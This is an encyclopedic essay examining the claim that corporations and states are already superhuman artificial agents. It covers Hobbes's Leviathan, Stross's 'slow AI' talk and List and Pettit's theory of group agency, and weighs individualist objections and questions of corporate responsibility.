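# The argument that corporations and states are already superhuman goal-pursuing agents

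## The claim, who has made it, and the steps it rests on

Large organisations outlive their members, command more money and labour than any one person, and sometimes do things that no single member chose. Some writers conclude from these facts that states and business corporations are artificial agents with their own goals and superhuman powers, and that people have lived among such agents for several centuries. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man in 1651. In the twenty-first century, a computer scientist, a science fiction novelist and a professor of politics, among others, have taken up the idea again with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Many people fear that future AI will be a powerful artificial agent whose goals conflict with those of the humans around it, and some of these writers think that description already fits oil companies.

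In its simplest form, the claim is that corporations and states are already superhuman agents that pursue far-reaching goals. Much of the disagreement about it starts with what these words mean.

An *agent* is a system that has goals and representations of the world, and uses its representations to pursue its goals. A *goal* is an outcome the system acts to bring about. A *representation* is anything inside the system that stands for how things are outside it, such as a belief, a map or a sales ledger. In *The Handover*, the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman (2023) uses the thermostat as an example of action without thought, since it turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why. A thermostat could still be counted as a very simple agent, with one goal (twenty degrees) and one representation (the current temperature), though on a stricter reading it is only a switch.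 Calling a company an agent therefore tells us little unless we also say how complex its goals and representations are.

A *group agent* is an organised group that is itself an agent, over and above its members. The difficulty is mostly in the phrase "over and above". Four friends carrying a piano upstairs share a goal, but what each friend wants and believes fully explains what happens to the piano. Calling a firm a group agent means that it has aims or beliefs that a full account of what its members want and believe would miss.

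An agent's *goal reach* is how far the outcomes it acts to bring about extend in time and space, and how many people they involve. Wanting lunch has a reach of an hour and one person. Planting an avenue of oaks for a town has a reach of a century or more and many thousands of people, most of them unborn. Reach differs from *lifespan*, which is how long an entity exists. A shop that has stayed in one family for two hundred years but never planned past the next season has a long lifespan and a short reach. A provisional government that writes a constitution and lasts nine months has a short lifespan and a long reach.

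*Superhuman* means better than any individual human at a stated task or in a stated respect, so a forklift truck is superhuman at lifting. *Superintelligence* is a much stronger term, for a system far better than the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. An agent is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that conflict with those of its makers or the people it affects. That a company is superhuman, that it is superintelligent and that it is misaligned are three different claims, and writers who compare companies with AI do not all make the same one.

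### An artificial man with a job to do

In the Introduction to *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) argues that life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part within, so an engine that moves itself by springs and wheels, as a watch does, has an artificial life. He says humans can go further and make an artificial man, the state, which is "of greater stature and strength" than the natural man it exists to protect. He compares its parts to those of a person. Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, counsellors are its memory, and laws are its artificial reason and will. The safety of the people is "its Businesse", concord is its health, and civil war is its death.

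That already meets most of the definition of an agent given above, since it has a purpose, a store of information, something that decides, and limbs. Hobbes leaves until chapters 16 and 17 of *Leviathan* the harder question of how a crowd of people with different wishes could have one will. His answer is representation, in roughly the sense in which a lawyer represents a client. For Hobbes, a *person* is anyone who speaks or acts, for himself or for somebody else (he traces the word to the Latin for an actor's mask). A multitude becomes one person only when every member authorises the same man or assembly to speak and act for all of them. It counts as one because its representative is one, even though its members still differ as much as before. Where the representative is an assembly, the majority's voice counts as everyone's. Hobbes saw that an assembly with an even number of members can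 tie and fail to decide, and that one in which each member holds a veto is often unable to decide when it matters most, above all in war.

Hobbes thinks people need this device because mere agreement does not last. When each follows his own judgement, they get in one another's way, and a crowd that unites for a single battle falls apart once the enemy has gone. Hobbes considers the objection that bees and ants live together without a government. He replies that among bees the common good and the private good are the same and agreement comes by nature, whereas men compete for honour, think themselves wiser than their rulers, and agree only by covenant. So they must hand their strength to one man or one assembly that can reduce all their wills "unto one Will". Hobbes calls the result a "Mortall God".

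Kings and members of assemblies die, so in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* Hobbes argues that the artificial man also needs an "Artificiall Eternity of life", by which he means a rule of succession. Without one, the people would fall back into war whenever a ruler died. The founders therefore build in long life on purpose, because they want their security to be perpetual.

Hobbes thinks the danger comes from the people who run the state, and does not suggest that the state's own purposes run against those of its makers. Anyone who acts for the people also has private interests, including those of family and friends, and mostly puts them first when they conflict with the public interest. In an assembly, the absence of a few members can also undo today everything that was decided yesterday. Hobbes prefers a monarch partly because a king's riches depend on those of his subjects and a king cannot disagree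 with himself.

### The AI textbook's test

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works on robotics, reached a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). Kuipers tested corporations against the definition of an agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook. That definition counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce effects (hands, motors, text on a screen).

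Even a thermostat meets this standard, but Kuipers adds that an intelligent agent must also hold knowledge and draw inferences from it. In a corporation, he says, some of the knowledge is in databases, reports and memos, but most is in the heads and skills of the staff, including their sense of how this particular company does things. Some of the inference follows fixed business procedures. The rest starts with one person's decision, which other members check against the company's goals and priorities before anyone acts on it. Kuipers defines "corporate entities" as legal constructs, made up of other agents, that can own property, sign contracts, sue and face prosecution. They include unions, charities, churches and governments as well as businesses.

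Kuipers argues that a company is a separate agent from the person who runs it, citing Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He says this could not have happened if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He grants that the firing can equally be described as politics among a few senior managers, but he sees no conflict between the two descriptions. In his view, politics is how the company makes decisions, much as excitation and inhibition among neurons determine which signal prevails. He thinks a company's independence comes in degrees, and that a tiny corporation is for practical purposes the same agent as the people who set it up.

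The forum post *The UFAI among us* argues for the same conclusion by looking at goals. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", forum slang for AI whose goals are bad for humans.) Suppose that Joe works for Apple and wants more money for himself. If Apple's goals were just its employees' goals, we would expect Apple to try to enrich Joe and to give to his favourite charity. Instead, it tries to enrich Apple. The company seems to have taken on Joe's desire to enrich "me", with "me" now meaning Apple. One commenter replied that making money for Apple is a roundabout way of making money for its shareholders, who are human beings. Another reply was that executive pay at some American firms suggests that some employees do get their companies to enrich them.

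### Stronger, or also smarter?

None of this yet makes companies or states cleverer than people, and the writers differ most plainly here.

Runciman distinguishes two things a group can become, a collective body and a collective mind. He illustrates them with a management training exercise in which a team has to cross an imaginary river (a grey carpet) using a few islands (sheets of paper) that are too far apart for anyone to cross alone. The members need a collective body to form something like a bridge and a collective mind to agree on a plan. A group can also have one without the other. People lashed together can form a bridge whatever they think about it, and mathematicians who pool their ideas on a hard problem have a collective mind without needing a collective body.

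On Runciman's reading, Hobbes's state has the strength of a collective body but no intelligence of its own. Runciman rejects the historian of science George Dyson's reading of Leviathan as a distributed artificial organism, something close to an artificial neural network. Hobbes never calls the state a thinking machine. It moves as a watch does, because its parts work together. Hobbes thought groups tended, if anything, to be stupider than the people in them, since crowds riot and parliaments posture, and he wanted a state that would run under a foolish monarch as well as under a wise one. He does give the artificial man a memory and an artificial reason, but the memory consists of counsellors and the reason consists of laws, so this is weak evidence that the state itself thinks. Runciman says the state has "superagency", meaning that its decisions, good and bad, are recognisably human and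 only their consequences are on a scale beyond any individual.

Runciman's own claim is larger. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a coming moment when machine technology changes human life beyond recognition. Runciman argues that one such change has already happened, and he calls it the "First Singularity". Over the past two centuries, economic growth rose sharply after millennia of being close to flat, and life expectancy more than doubled. He says modern states and corporations "facilitated" this change, though he acknowledges that it has other names and explanations, including the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck. He also acknowledges that big, long-lived organisations are not new, but says ancient Rome was not a robot. Modern organisations differ because people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little else in common, yet much the same blueprint has made both of them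 rich. Runciman considers an organisation that works regardless of its people and location to be already robot-like.

He makes the point about individuals more bluntly in an interview with the journalist Helen Lewis, Lewis and Runciman (2023). Selling books by post, he says there, was an idea about a hundred years old when Jeff Bezos founded Amazon, and Bezos's genius was for building a company. A person alone with the most brilliant idea in the world will take over nothing "but your shed". (Runciman had already taken the comparison to AI researchers themselves, with the talk *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017) in a symposium at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference.)

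Kuipers calls corporations intelligent but rates them below individuals in some respects. He thinks a corporation itself is probably not conscious and so cannot feel shame or regret. It also lacks imagination, the ability to envision a situation that does not yet exist. In 2012 he wrote that individuals are far better at innovative design than computers or committees. But he finds corporations superhuman in wealth and staying power. Compound interest becomes powerful only after several decades, which suits an owner with no fixed lifespan. Firms such as Exxon negotiate with sovereign states as equals, and are weaker than a few of them but stronger than most.

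*The UFAI among us* makes the strongest claim about intellect, that corporations have "more intellectual capacity than a person". But the post also says that, as AI designs, corporations pass information down a hierarchy well and up it badly, and are even worse at combining the small signals in their members' judgements. In this respect, it compares them to AI from the 1970s.

### Slow AIs

Hobbes's artificial man, the state, goes wrong by falling apart, whereas the modern complaint is that such an agent holds together but works towards the wrong ends. The best-known version of this complaint is *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of a talk that the British novelist Charles Stross gave at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017.

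Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs, and so dates the arrival of artificial intelligence to some time between 1553 and 1844. In 1844 the British government passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which let people register a company for a fee. Founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. In the talk as delivered, Stross reads out an eighteenth-century lawyer's definition of a corporation, a body of many individuals with "perpetual succession under an artificial form", and asks the audience whether it sounds like a piece of software. He says that corporations have goals and a life cycle, and that they eat one another. They replace their people much as a body replaces its cells, and can remove even a chief executive who harms them. He likens them to hives of bees or ants, a comparison Hobbes had argued does not hold for human beings.

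The talk centres on a thought experiment from writing on AI risk, the paperclip maximiser. An imaginary AI has a single goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It can improve itself but cannot change the goal, so it converts all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, whatever that does to the people who built it. Elon Musk worries about such machines. Stross replies that several of Musk's own companies already are such machines. Tesla maximises batteries, SpaceX maximises payload in orbit, SolarCity maximises solar panels, and the underlying design of all three maximises the return to shareholders.

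Stross says that all corporations, whatever they sell, share a hidden goal of revenue, because a company that makes no money goes bust or is bought by a bigger one. In the written version he adds a term from AI theory, *instrumental convergence*, which means that agents with quite different final goals tend to converge on the same means, in this case money. His wording could mean that a brewery's final goal is beer and it needs money to keep making it, or that its final goal is money and beer is the means. He says firms mostly raise revenue by doing what they openly claim to do, but sometimes they do it by changing their environment, through lobbyists and, when they can get away with it, bribes.

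His longest example is the car. He concedes that the car industry alone is not a pure paperclip maximiser. But when he considers it together with oil companies, road builders and accident insurers, he sees the outline of a maximising "ecosystem" that kills about one and a quarter million people a year on the roads as a side effect of selling cars. The example is vivid, but the supposed agent is now a group of industries rather than a single company like Tesla. The group has no board or budget of its own, so somebody who accepts that a company is an agent could reasonably doubt that four industries together form one.

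Stross also qualifies the picture more than those who repeat it usually do. He says that existing corporations, unlike the imaginary paperclip machine, have several agendas at once: their overt goal, profit, expansion into new areas, and the wishes of whoever runs them. He claims almost nothing about their intellect, and describes his slow AIs as powerful, hard to stop and driven by bad aims. The writer of Boing Boing's report on the talk says that he and the author Ted Chiang also see corporations as slow AIs that optimise one kind of growth ahead of any moral consideration.

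Kuipers partly agrees with this. He argues that the corporations that survive competition are those that concentrate on getting and keeping wealth, and that they then spend some of it on influencing voters and laws. He sketches a future in which humans are subjugated but do not face extinction, "any more than do the chicken or the dairy cow", though he does not think it inevitable. In his view, many corporations behave as decent members of society, and the law allows the others to do the same. Unlike Stross, who thinks corporations are misaligned by design, Kuipers treats misalignment as a fault that some corporations have.

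They also differ over which institutions the argument covers. Stross's slow AIs are companies, and governments appear in his account as captives or imitators of companies. One commenter under *The UFAI among us* found it telling that people who call corporations unfriendly superintelligences never seem to think of governments and religions. That criticism doesn't apply to Kuipers, who puts governments and churches in the same category as companies, or to Runciman, who treats the United Kingdom and BP as two examples of one kind of thing. Runciman credits states and corporations with helping to conquer poverty and disease, but also holds them responsible for global wars and colonial exploitation. He writes that if the world ends, states and corporations will have done it.

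### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets the argument out premise by premise. Taken together, their versions rest on four steps, concerning agency, reach, ability and what follows for AI, and some of these could hold even if others failed. Reach depends on agency, because a thing without goals has no goal reach. Ability does not depend on agency, since a forklift can lift more than a person without having goals. Firms and states could also have agency, reach and ability without anything following about AI.

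1. Agency: some corporations and states are agents in their own right. For this to hold, such a group must have something that represents its situation, and goals that survive when its members come and go. Its acts must also fit one consistent set of goals fairly well. The degree to which they do is the group's *unity*, and an assembly that reverses itself with every change in attendance, as Hobbes feared, would have very little. Finally, the members' own aims must fail to explain what the group does, or explain it only very clumsily. Otherwise Joe, the shareholders and the executives are the agents, and "Apple" is a convenient name for them. Philosophers have worked out formal conditions for all this, which the next section takes up. The step does not need every company to pass, and Kuipers himself leaves out the tiny ones.

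2. Reach: the goals of these agents lie further off, in time or space or across more people, than an individual's goals do. A reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2023), writing on *The Handover*, put the thought in a phrase when describing Runciman's artificial persons, which can pursue "projects and purposes that outlive humans". To support it one needs evidence about what firms and states aim at. Their age is not such evidence. Kuipers calls corporations potentially immortal, Runciman says that all of them must die eventually, and Stross has the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, falling from sixty years in the 1950s to under twenty, but none of this shows how far ahead any company looks. Nor are consequences enough. Runciman's superagency is a claim about consequences, and a factory's smoke can change the air for centuries though nobody at the factory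 aimed at anything past the end of the year. The comparison also has to be fair to individuals, who sometimes act for distant strangers and for descendants they will never meet.

3. Ability: these agents are superhuman. For this to hold in a way that matters, they must do better than any individual at tasks that help them to reach their goals, and someone has to name the tasks. Strength, wealth and endurance are the easy ones, and Hobbes needed nothing more. Superintelligence would take a great deal more, and how much more depends partly on which kind one means, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a collective kind, made up of many smaller intellects, among the possible ones. The ability must also belong to the organised group. If a firm designs well only because one brilliant designer works there, then the designer has the ability and the firm has the designer.

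4. Inference to AI: something follows from all this about artificial intelligence. Here the features that firms and states share with an advanced AI system would have to be the ones that make such a system dangerous, or manageable, and the features they do not share would have to make no difference to the conclusion. The most obvious unshared feature is that firms and states consist of people. The writers already point different ways, since Kuipers thinks the risk of a robot takeover very small while Stross expects laws that cope badly with slow AIs to cope worse with fast ones. One can take the comparison to mean that far-reaching artificial goals are nothing new, and that people have had a few centuries of practice at living beside them. One can also use it to pick out what would be new, which is an agent with goals of that kind and nobody inside it who could object, leak or resign.

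## What makes a group an agent

Kuipers borrowed his definition of an agent from an AI textbook, and it is loose enough to admit a thermostat. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit wanted something stricter for their book *Group Agency* (2011), which has since become a standard work on whether organisations can have goals of their own. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates their definition. An agent is a thing, in some environment, that has:

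- representational states, which encode how things are (its beliefs, or whatever does the work of beliefs);
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its desires or goals);
- a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of these states, so that it pursues the goals in line with the beliefs.

In List's example, someone believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to the kitchen. Explaining the walk requires both the belief and the desire, since a person who wanted tea but believed there was none in the kitchen would go to the shop.

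### Pettit's tidying robot

The main example of an agent in List and Pettit's book is a robot, which helps because few people would credit a robot with an inner life. As Pettit describes it, the robot moves around a surface on wheels and uses grippers and levers to stand up any bottle that is lying on its side. Because the bottles vary in size, shape, distance and direction, the robot must detect the details of each scene and adjust its movements to them. Whatever inside the robot tracks the bottle's position is its representation, and whatever makes it stop once the bottle is upright is its goal.

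Pettit requires an agent's pattern of behavior to survive changes both in its situation and in its own internals. A robot that sets fallen bottles upright still succeeds when the bottle is fatter or in the far corner. If it gets a new camera or one wheel slips, it rights the bottle by some other sequence of movements. A machine that swings its arm every thirty seconds might knock a bottle upright by luck, but it isn't trying to, and it fails as soon as anyone moves the bottle an inch. A thermostat does better than that machine, but it tracks one quantity and has one response, so there are few changes for its pattern to survive.

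A supermarket chain represents its situation in its stock records and its reports on rivals' prices. The profit margin in its annual budget is a goal, and it acts by placing orders, changing prices and hiring people. Applying the robot's test to the chain means first changing its situation, for example by having a competitor open across the road or a supplier go bankrupt. The next step is to change its internal workings, by having half the managers leave and installing a new computer system. If the chain keeps trying to maintain the same margin through all this, by whatever means the circumstances allow, the goal looks like the chain's own. If the pattern disappears when one buying director retires, the goal was probably hers. Staff turnover in a company is roughly equivalent to the robot's new camera, and it happens all the time, so people could actually run this test.

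The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation's "internal decision structure" holds the pattern steady while the people change. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises this structure as an organisational flow chart plus the rules for making corporate decisions. It subordinates and combines individuals' intentions and actions, so the same event can also be described as an act of the corporation. For example, seven directors raising their hands is also, under the rules, the company buying a mine. French concluded that a corporation is itself an agent and not just the sum of its members' agency.

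List thinks a group can be an agent even if its members fight for years over what it should be doing, as long as an outside observer still has to treat it as an agent to explain its overall behaviour. A company that quarrelled so badly that its actions no longer fit any one set of goals would presumably fail this test.

### The argument from explanation

All this shows what a group agent would be. It leaves open whether there are any, because one can always say that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is shorthand for what Microsoft's managers, directors or shareholders intend. List's main reply is an *indispensability argument*, which moves from what we need in order to explain the world to what the world contains. In outline:

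1. We can't make sense of the behaviour of certain organised groups unless we ascribe goals and beliefs to the groups themselves.
2. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for thinking that it really has the property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for thinking that these groups really are agents.

The evidence that groups can be agents comes from social science. The economic theory of the firm treats a company as a single decision-maker with a single aim. The "realist" school in international relations treats states the same way, and scholars often model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

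This establishes that economists and political scientists talk about groups as agents and find it useful. For such talk to be indispensable, an account in terms of the members has to fail, or at least do much worse. List has a further reason for thinking it will, the formal result that consistent individuals can produce inconsistent majority decisions, which the next section discusses. How well the single-agent models fit real firms, whose managers have interests of their own, is also partly an empirical question. So far, the premise is plausible for some firms and states and unproven for most.

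The other premise takes the argument from the claim that it's useful to treat groups as agents to the claim that they really are agents. List bases it on the *naturalistic ontological attitude*, a position in the philosophy of science that recommends relying on our best scientific theories to decide what exists. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields, for example, because we can't explain certain physical phenomena without them. One obvious worry is that we may also need idealisations that aren't literally true. Engineers who design a water pipe treat water as a continuous substance, and could hardly manage otherwise, although water consists of molecules with gaps between them. List can answer that the justification is only provisional and fails when there is a special reason for doubt, as chemistry provides for water. A sceptic about groups will reply that a group's members are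 like the molecules. The parallel is imperfect, because consisting of molecules conflicts with being continuous, but it's not obvious that consisting of people conflicts with having goals, since people themselves consist of cells and have goals.

The usual test of whether ascribing goals to something explains its behaviour is the *intentional stance*, a method that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed. We treat the thing as if it had beliefs and desires, predict what it would do if it acted sensibly on them, and check whether the predictions come true. The method doesn't help with a volcano or the solar system, which we can predict better from causes and laws of nature, an approach Dennett calls the *physical stance*. The intentional stance works well for people and complex animals, and List and others argue that it works for firms too.

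Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system by definition, whereas List treats such predictability only as evidence that the thing satisfies the three conditions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that you can drive but isn't what the ability to drive consists in.

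The difference between Dennett's and List's views can matter for companies. A subsidiary that exists only to carry out its parent company's orders counts as an agent on a literal reading of Dennett's wording, because we could predict its behaviour quite well by treating it as one. On List's view, we would still have to ask where the goals and beliefs are, and they are at the parent company. A ventriloquist's dummy raises the same difficulty.

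List also treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with social instead of electronic hardware. This draws on an old idea in the philosophy of mind, that agency is *multiply realisable*, meaning that different materials can support it. Humans are made of biological material, robots of electronics, and companies of people following procedures. Stross's slogan that corporations are slow AIs is therefore defensible, but only in a limited sense, because a company could be an artificial agent on List's definition even if it were not very intelligent and planned only a few days ahead.

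### Pedestrians, strikers, bonds and Steve Jobs

List uses the pedestrians on a street at a given moment as an example of a group that is clearly not an agent. Each pedestrian is going somewhere, but ascribing a shared destination to the group would not explain where any of them ends up.

Strikers are a harder case because they do act together. They may share the intention to stop work, and they all gain if the strike succeeds. List nonetheless attributes the agency to the individuals, since their own intentions explain what happens, and he says the same of villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. Joint action may be part of group agency but is not enough for it. The trade union that calls the strike could be a group agent if it has officers, funds, a rule book and aims that carry over from one dispute to the next. The strikers could then belong to a group agent, the union, without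 forming one just by striking together.

By List's standard, the bond market, where investors buy and sell governments' debts, is not an agent, because we can drop the talk of what it wants and lose only some brevity. Commentators often write that the market wants smaller deficits or has punished a reckless budget, and such talk can be a decent guide to what will happen. Prices absorb information about inflation and default quickly, which is a bit like having a representation, but the market has no goal. Buyers and sellers often disagree about where prices are heading, and when lenders hear of a reckless budget, each separately asks for a higher return, which raises the government's borrowing costs. If the deficit then fails to shrink, nothing in the market registers the failure and tries another method, as the robot would with a bottle that rolled away. Stross's "ecosystem" of industries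 around the car also seems not to be an agent by this standard.

One-person companies pose a different problem. If a plumber incorporates her business, the company owns the van, signs the contracts and can be sued, so the law treats it as distinct from her. Fourie distinguishes *legal personhood*, the status of being able to bear rights and duties, which a newborn baby has, from *legal agency*, the further ability to create or change rights and duties by acting. Neither amounts to having beliefs and intentions. The plumber's company is a legal person, but all of its beliefs and goals are hers, and if she sells it to somebody who prefers fitting kitchens, its goals change. It therefore fails the test of surviving a change of internals, which gives Kuipers a good reason to leave out tiny companies.

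A company begins to look like a separate agent when its founder can lose a power struggle within it, as Steve Jobs did at Apple in 1985. The board backed his opponent, the chief executive John Sculley, and Jobs left. Kuipers takes this as proof that Apple was a separate agent, and compares Jobs's relation to Apple to that of a heart or brain to a person. He adds that even a founder or chief executive keeps the job only as long as others see his actions as consistent with the company's goals.

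Kuipers's example shows that Apple was not the same thing as Jobs, but it doesn't show that Apple was an agent. A group of friends can throw out the friend who started the group, and that wouldn't make the remaining friends a group agent. To reach the stronger conclusion, we would need to know that "Apple removed Jobs" explains something that "Sculley and the directors removed Jobs" leaves out. It might, since the directors could remove him only because the company's rules made their votes an act of Apple. Perhaps other directors with the same duties and the same sales figures would have done the same. In that case the particular people matter less than the arrangement, just as the robot's particular camera matters less than how the robot is organized. If the outcome depended entirely on how Sculley and Jobs got along, the individualist has the better description. A single event can't settle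 this, since the test requires a pattern across many situations.

### "As if" it wanted something

When people say that a dry lawn is thirsty, they don't mean that the grass wants water. The American philosopher John Searle used the term *as-if intentionality* for such cases. *Intentionality* is the philosophers' word for the way beliefs, desires and similar states are about something. Searle contrasted the as-if kind with *intrinsic* intentionality, which human beings have when they are thirsty themselves. He held that people acting together can have "we-intentions", such as the intention that we push this car, which don't reduce to a set of "I push" intentions. But he placed them in the heads of individuals and saw no need for a group mind.

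The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez makes what Fourie considers the strongest sustained objection to group agency. He argues that only individuals have intrinsic intentionality, because only they have a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. In his view, we ascribe intentions to a group either by analogy with a person or because somebody, such as a legislature, has declared that we are to treat the group as though it had them. He says that actions always begin in the members, and that the corporation at most carries out and shapes what they intend.

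List replies that the same system can be correctly described at different levels. A doctor may need to describe a human body as a biophysical system, but someone who wants to know why people vote as they do or turn up for work has to describe the same bodies as agents. He adds that engineers can correctly describe a computer either as electricity flowing through microchips or as running software. By the same reasoning, a low-level description of a group, such as a record of who emailed whom, would leave room for a true high-level one.

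If you block a company's route to more revenue, it will often look for another, and a tidying robot will drive around an obstacle. A lawn described as thirsty does nothing about its thirst. Somebody who thinks that real goals need a conscious mind can still say that all three have goals only as-if. But the company and the robot adjust when they are blocked, and that is what matters to anybody standing in their way. A chess program with a merely as-if desire to win will still take your queen. This weaker sense of "goal" seems to be enough for the claim that corporations are goal-pursuing agents.

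Goal pursuit does not require consciousness, if consciousness means that there is something it feels like to be the thing in question. None of List and Pettit's three conditions requires feeling, and the robot meets them all. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) thinks that a large group might well be conscious too, and argues for this in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. Materialists think that minds are nothing more than suitably organised matter. They generally accept that rabbits are conscious, and would say the same of intelligent aliens with a very different anatomy. Roughly speaking, rabbits and such aliens both process a great deal of information in a connected way, monitor themselves, and respond flexibly to threats and opportunities. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States, taken as a large scattered object with people among its parts, does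 all of this as well. A materialist who denies that it is conscious therefore needs a reason other than its being spread out and made of people. The conclusion assumes materialism, and a reader may prefer to take it as a reason to doubt materialism instead. The case for corporate agency does not depend on Schwitzgebel's being right.

### Nothing there but people

An older objection, which does not depend on consciousness, is that only individuals act and are responsible for their actions. The philosopher H. D. Lewis made it shortly after the Second World War, when people were debating whether the Germans as a nation were responsible for the atrocities. According to Fourie, Lewis thought that talk of collective agency was at most shorthand for many individual acts.

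On the simplest individualist account, a group has a belief or goal when all or most of its members have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* lists such "summative accounts" among the main theories of group belief. They fail in ordinary cases, since a hospital can be set on closing a ward that most of its staff want to keep. The individualist then has to include the directors, the rules that give their votes force, and everyone's expectations about who will obey. This improved account is much harder to refute.

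Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, offers an account of that improved kind. She draws on Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who studies cooperation in children and chimpanzees. When a storm breaks, people may all run to the same shelter, each with the same aim but no common goal. Tomasello thinks that wild chimpanzees hunt monkeys this way. Each wants the prey for itself, and after the catch the strongest usually gets the most. Human hunters can share the goal of killing a particular antelope, take different roles, and each know that the others know the plan. Much later, around 150,000 years ago on Tomasello's account, groups became too large for everyone to know everyone. People then began to rely on norms that every member of a culture knows and expects strangers to follow.

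Spiegel calls what happens in all these cases synchronisation. Some procedure, often majority rule, combines individuals' intentions into a norm by which they act. They must all agree, at least tacitly, only that they are members of the group. When Russia wages a war of aggression, she says, individuals are synchronising with one another to wage it. She sees no reason to believe in an additional thing called "Russia" that intends the war.

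Spiegel then considers List and Pettit's reasons for believing in the additional thing. One is that treating a group as one agent makes explanations simpler. She agrees that it often does, but considers this a convenience. She compares it to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and pressure, whose laws are far simpler than those governing the individual particles of a gas but can be derived from them. She thinks social scientists, perhaps with help from AI, may increasingly be able to do the same for groups. This would be laborious, but nothing rules it out in principle.

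The comparison between groups and gases is a good one, but it may help defenders of group agency more than their critics. Physicists who learned to derive the gas laws from the behaviour of particles concluded that temperature is a matter of how the particles move, not that gases have no temperature. A defender of group agents can say that a company's goals are likewise a matter of how its members are organised, which would make the goals real but not mysterious.

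Another of List and Pettit's reasons depends on *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. List and Pettit say that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' contributions, with no extra force involved. They also say that the group's attitude on an issue need not match its members' attitudes, because simple voting can lead to contradiction. A working group, they say, must therefore combine opinions less directly and "develop a mind of its own". Spiegel sees no need to bring in a new mind. She answers that when voting produces a contradiction, we should either say that the attempt to form a group view has failed or adjust the rules until the members can accept the result.

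Much then depends on List and Pettit's analogy with the brain. We can't predict what a person will do by tracking neurons, so we speak of the person's beliefs, and they think we should treat groups the same way. Spiegel objects that we have independent indications that people have minds, whereas with groups we have only the convenience of talking as if they did. She has a point if we believe other people are agents because we know our own minds. List instead bases that belief on its value in explaining behaviour. Without it, he points out, we would have to describe people as we describe molecules in a gas, and would lose most of psychology, law and social science. On that basis firms and people face the same standard, though people might meet it far better.

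Spiegel holds that individuals are the only things anyone can interact with or intervene on. Suppose a company cheats its customers, and the authorities remove everyone who took part but leave the sales targets, bonus scheme and reporting lines unchanged. If the cheating stops, those individuals were the cause. If their replacements are cheating within two years, the arrangement produces the conduct with almost any staff. Spiegel could accept the second result, since she favours prescribing transparent organisational structures with named people who answer for failures. She would still refuse to call the arrangement an agent, but she and List would then make the same predictions about the company, and the argument that it is a persistent force in the world would not depend on her using that word.

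Another puzzle is how a group agent could come to exist. Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013) discusses Pettit's account, on which a set of individuals becomes a corporate person when it "gets its act together" by undertaking to reason as a group. But undertaking something is an act, so if the group does it, the group must already be an agent. A natural answer is that the founders do it as individuals, by agreeing to rules and keeping to them, and the group gradually becomes an agent as the rules come to work regardless of who follows them. On this view, the plumber's company might become an agent in its own right after thirty years, when it has two hundred employees.

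### Agents without blame

A company could pursue goals and still not be the sort of thing that anyone can sensibly blame. List himself says that his three conditions do not guarantee *moral* agency, which is more demanding. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), by the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, starts from what they call the standard view, that adult human beings are responsible for their actions while animals, robots and groups are not. They defend the part about robots with Alfred Mele's theory of autonomy, on which it matters how an agent acquired its values as well as what it can do now. If somebody brainwashed a woman in her sleep and she woke up ruthless, she might reason as well as anyone, but she would hardly be responsible for her ruthlessness. On this theory a robot is always in her position, because engineers gave it whatever values it has. Even a robot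 with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack the history that responsibility requires. Hakli and Mäkelä argue for the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), which List reads as directed against the responsibility of collective agents too.

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument seems weaker for companies than for robots. Founders write a company's purposes into its charter, much as engineers might set a robot's, but members with their own values and histories then revise those purposes over decades. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends the opposite view, that organised groups which qualify as moral agents can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members. In any case, Hakli and Mäkelä's argument concerns blame. If it succeeds, the tidying robot is not at fault when it breaks a bottle, but it was still trying to set the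 bottle upright.

Some people argue that groups must be agents because we need to hold them responsible. List takes an example from Pettit, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible, with penalties on its assets or its licence to operate, might have closed the gap. Members are still responsible for their own part, as officers who carried out a decision, as directors or owners who authorised it, or as designers of the organisation, but he sees no reason to expect their shares to add up to the whole.

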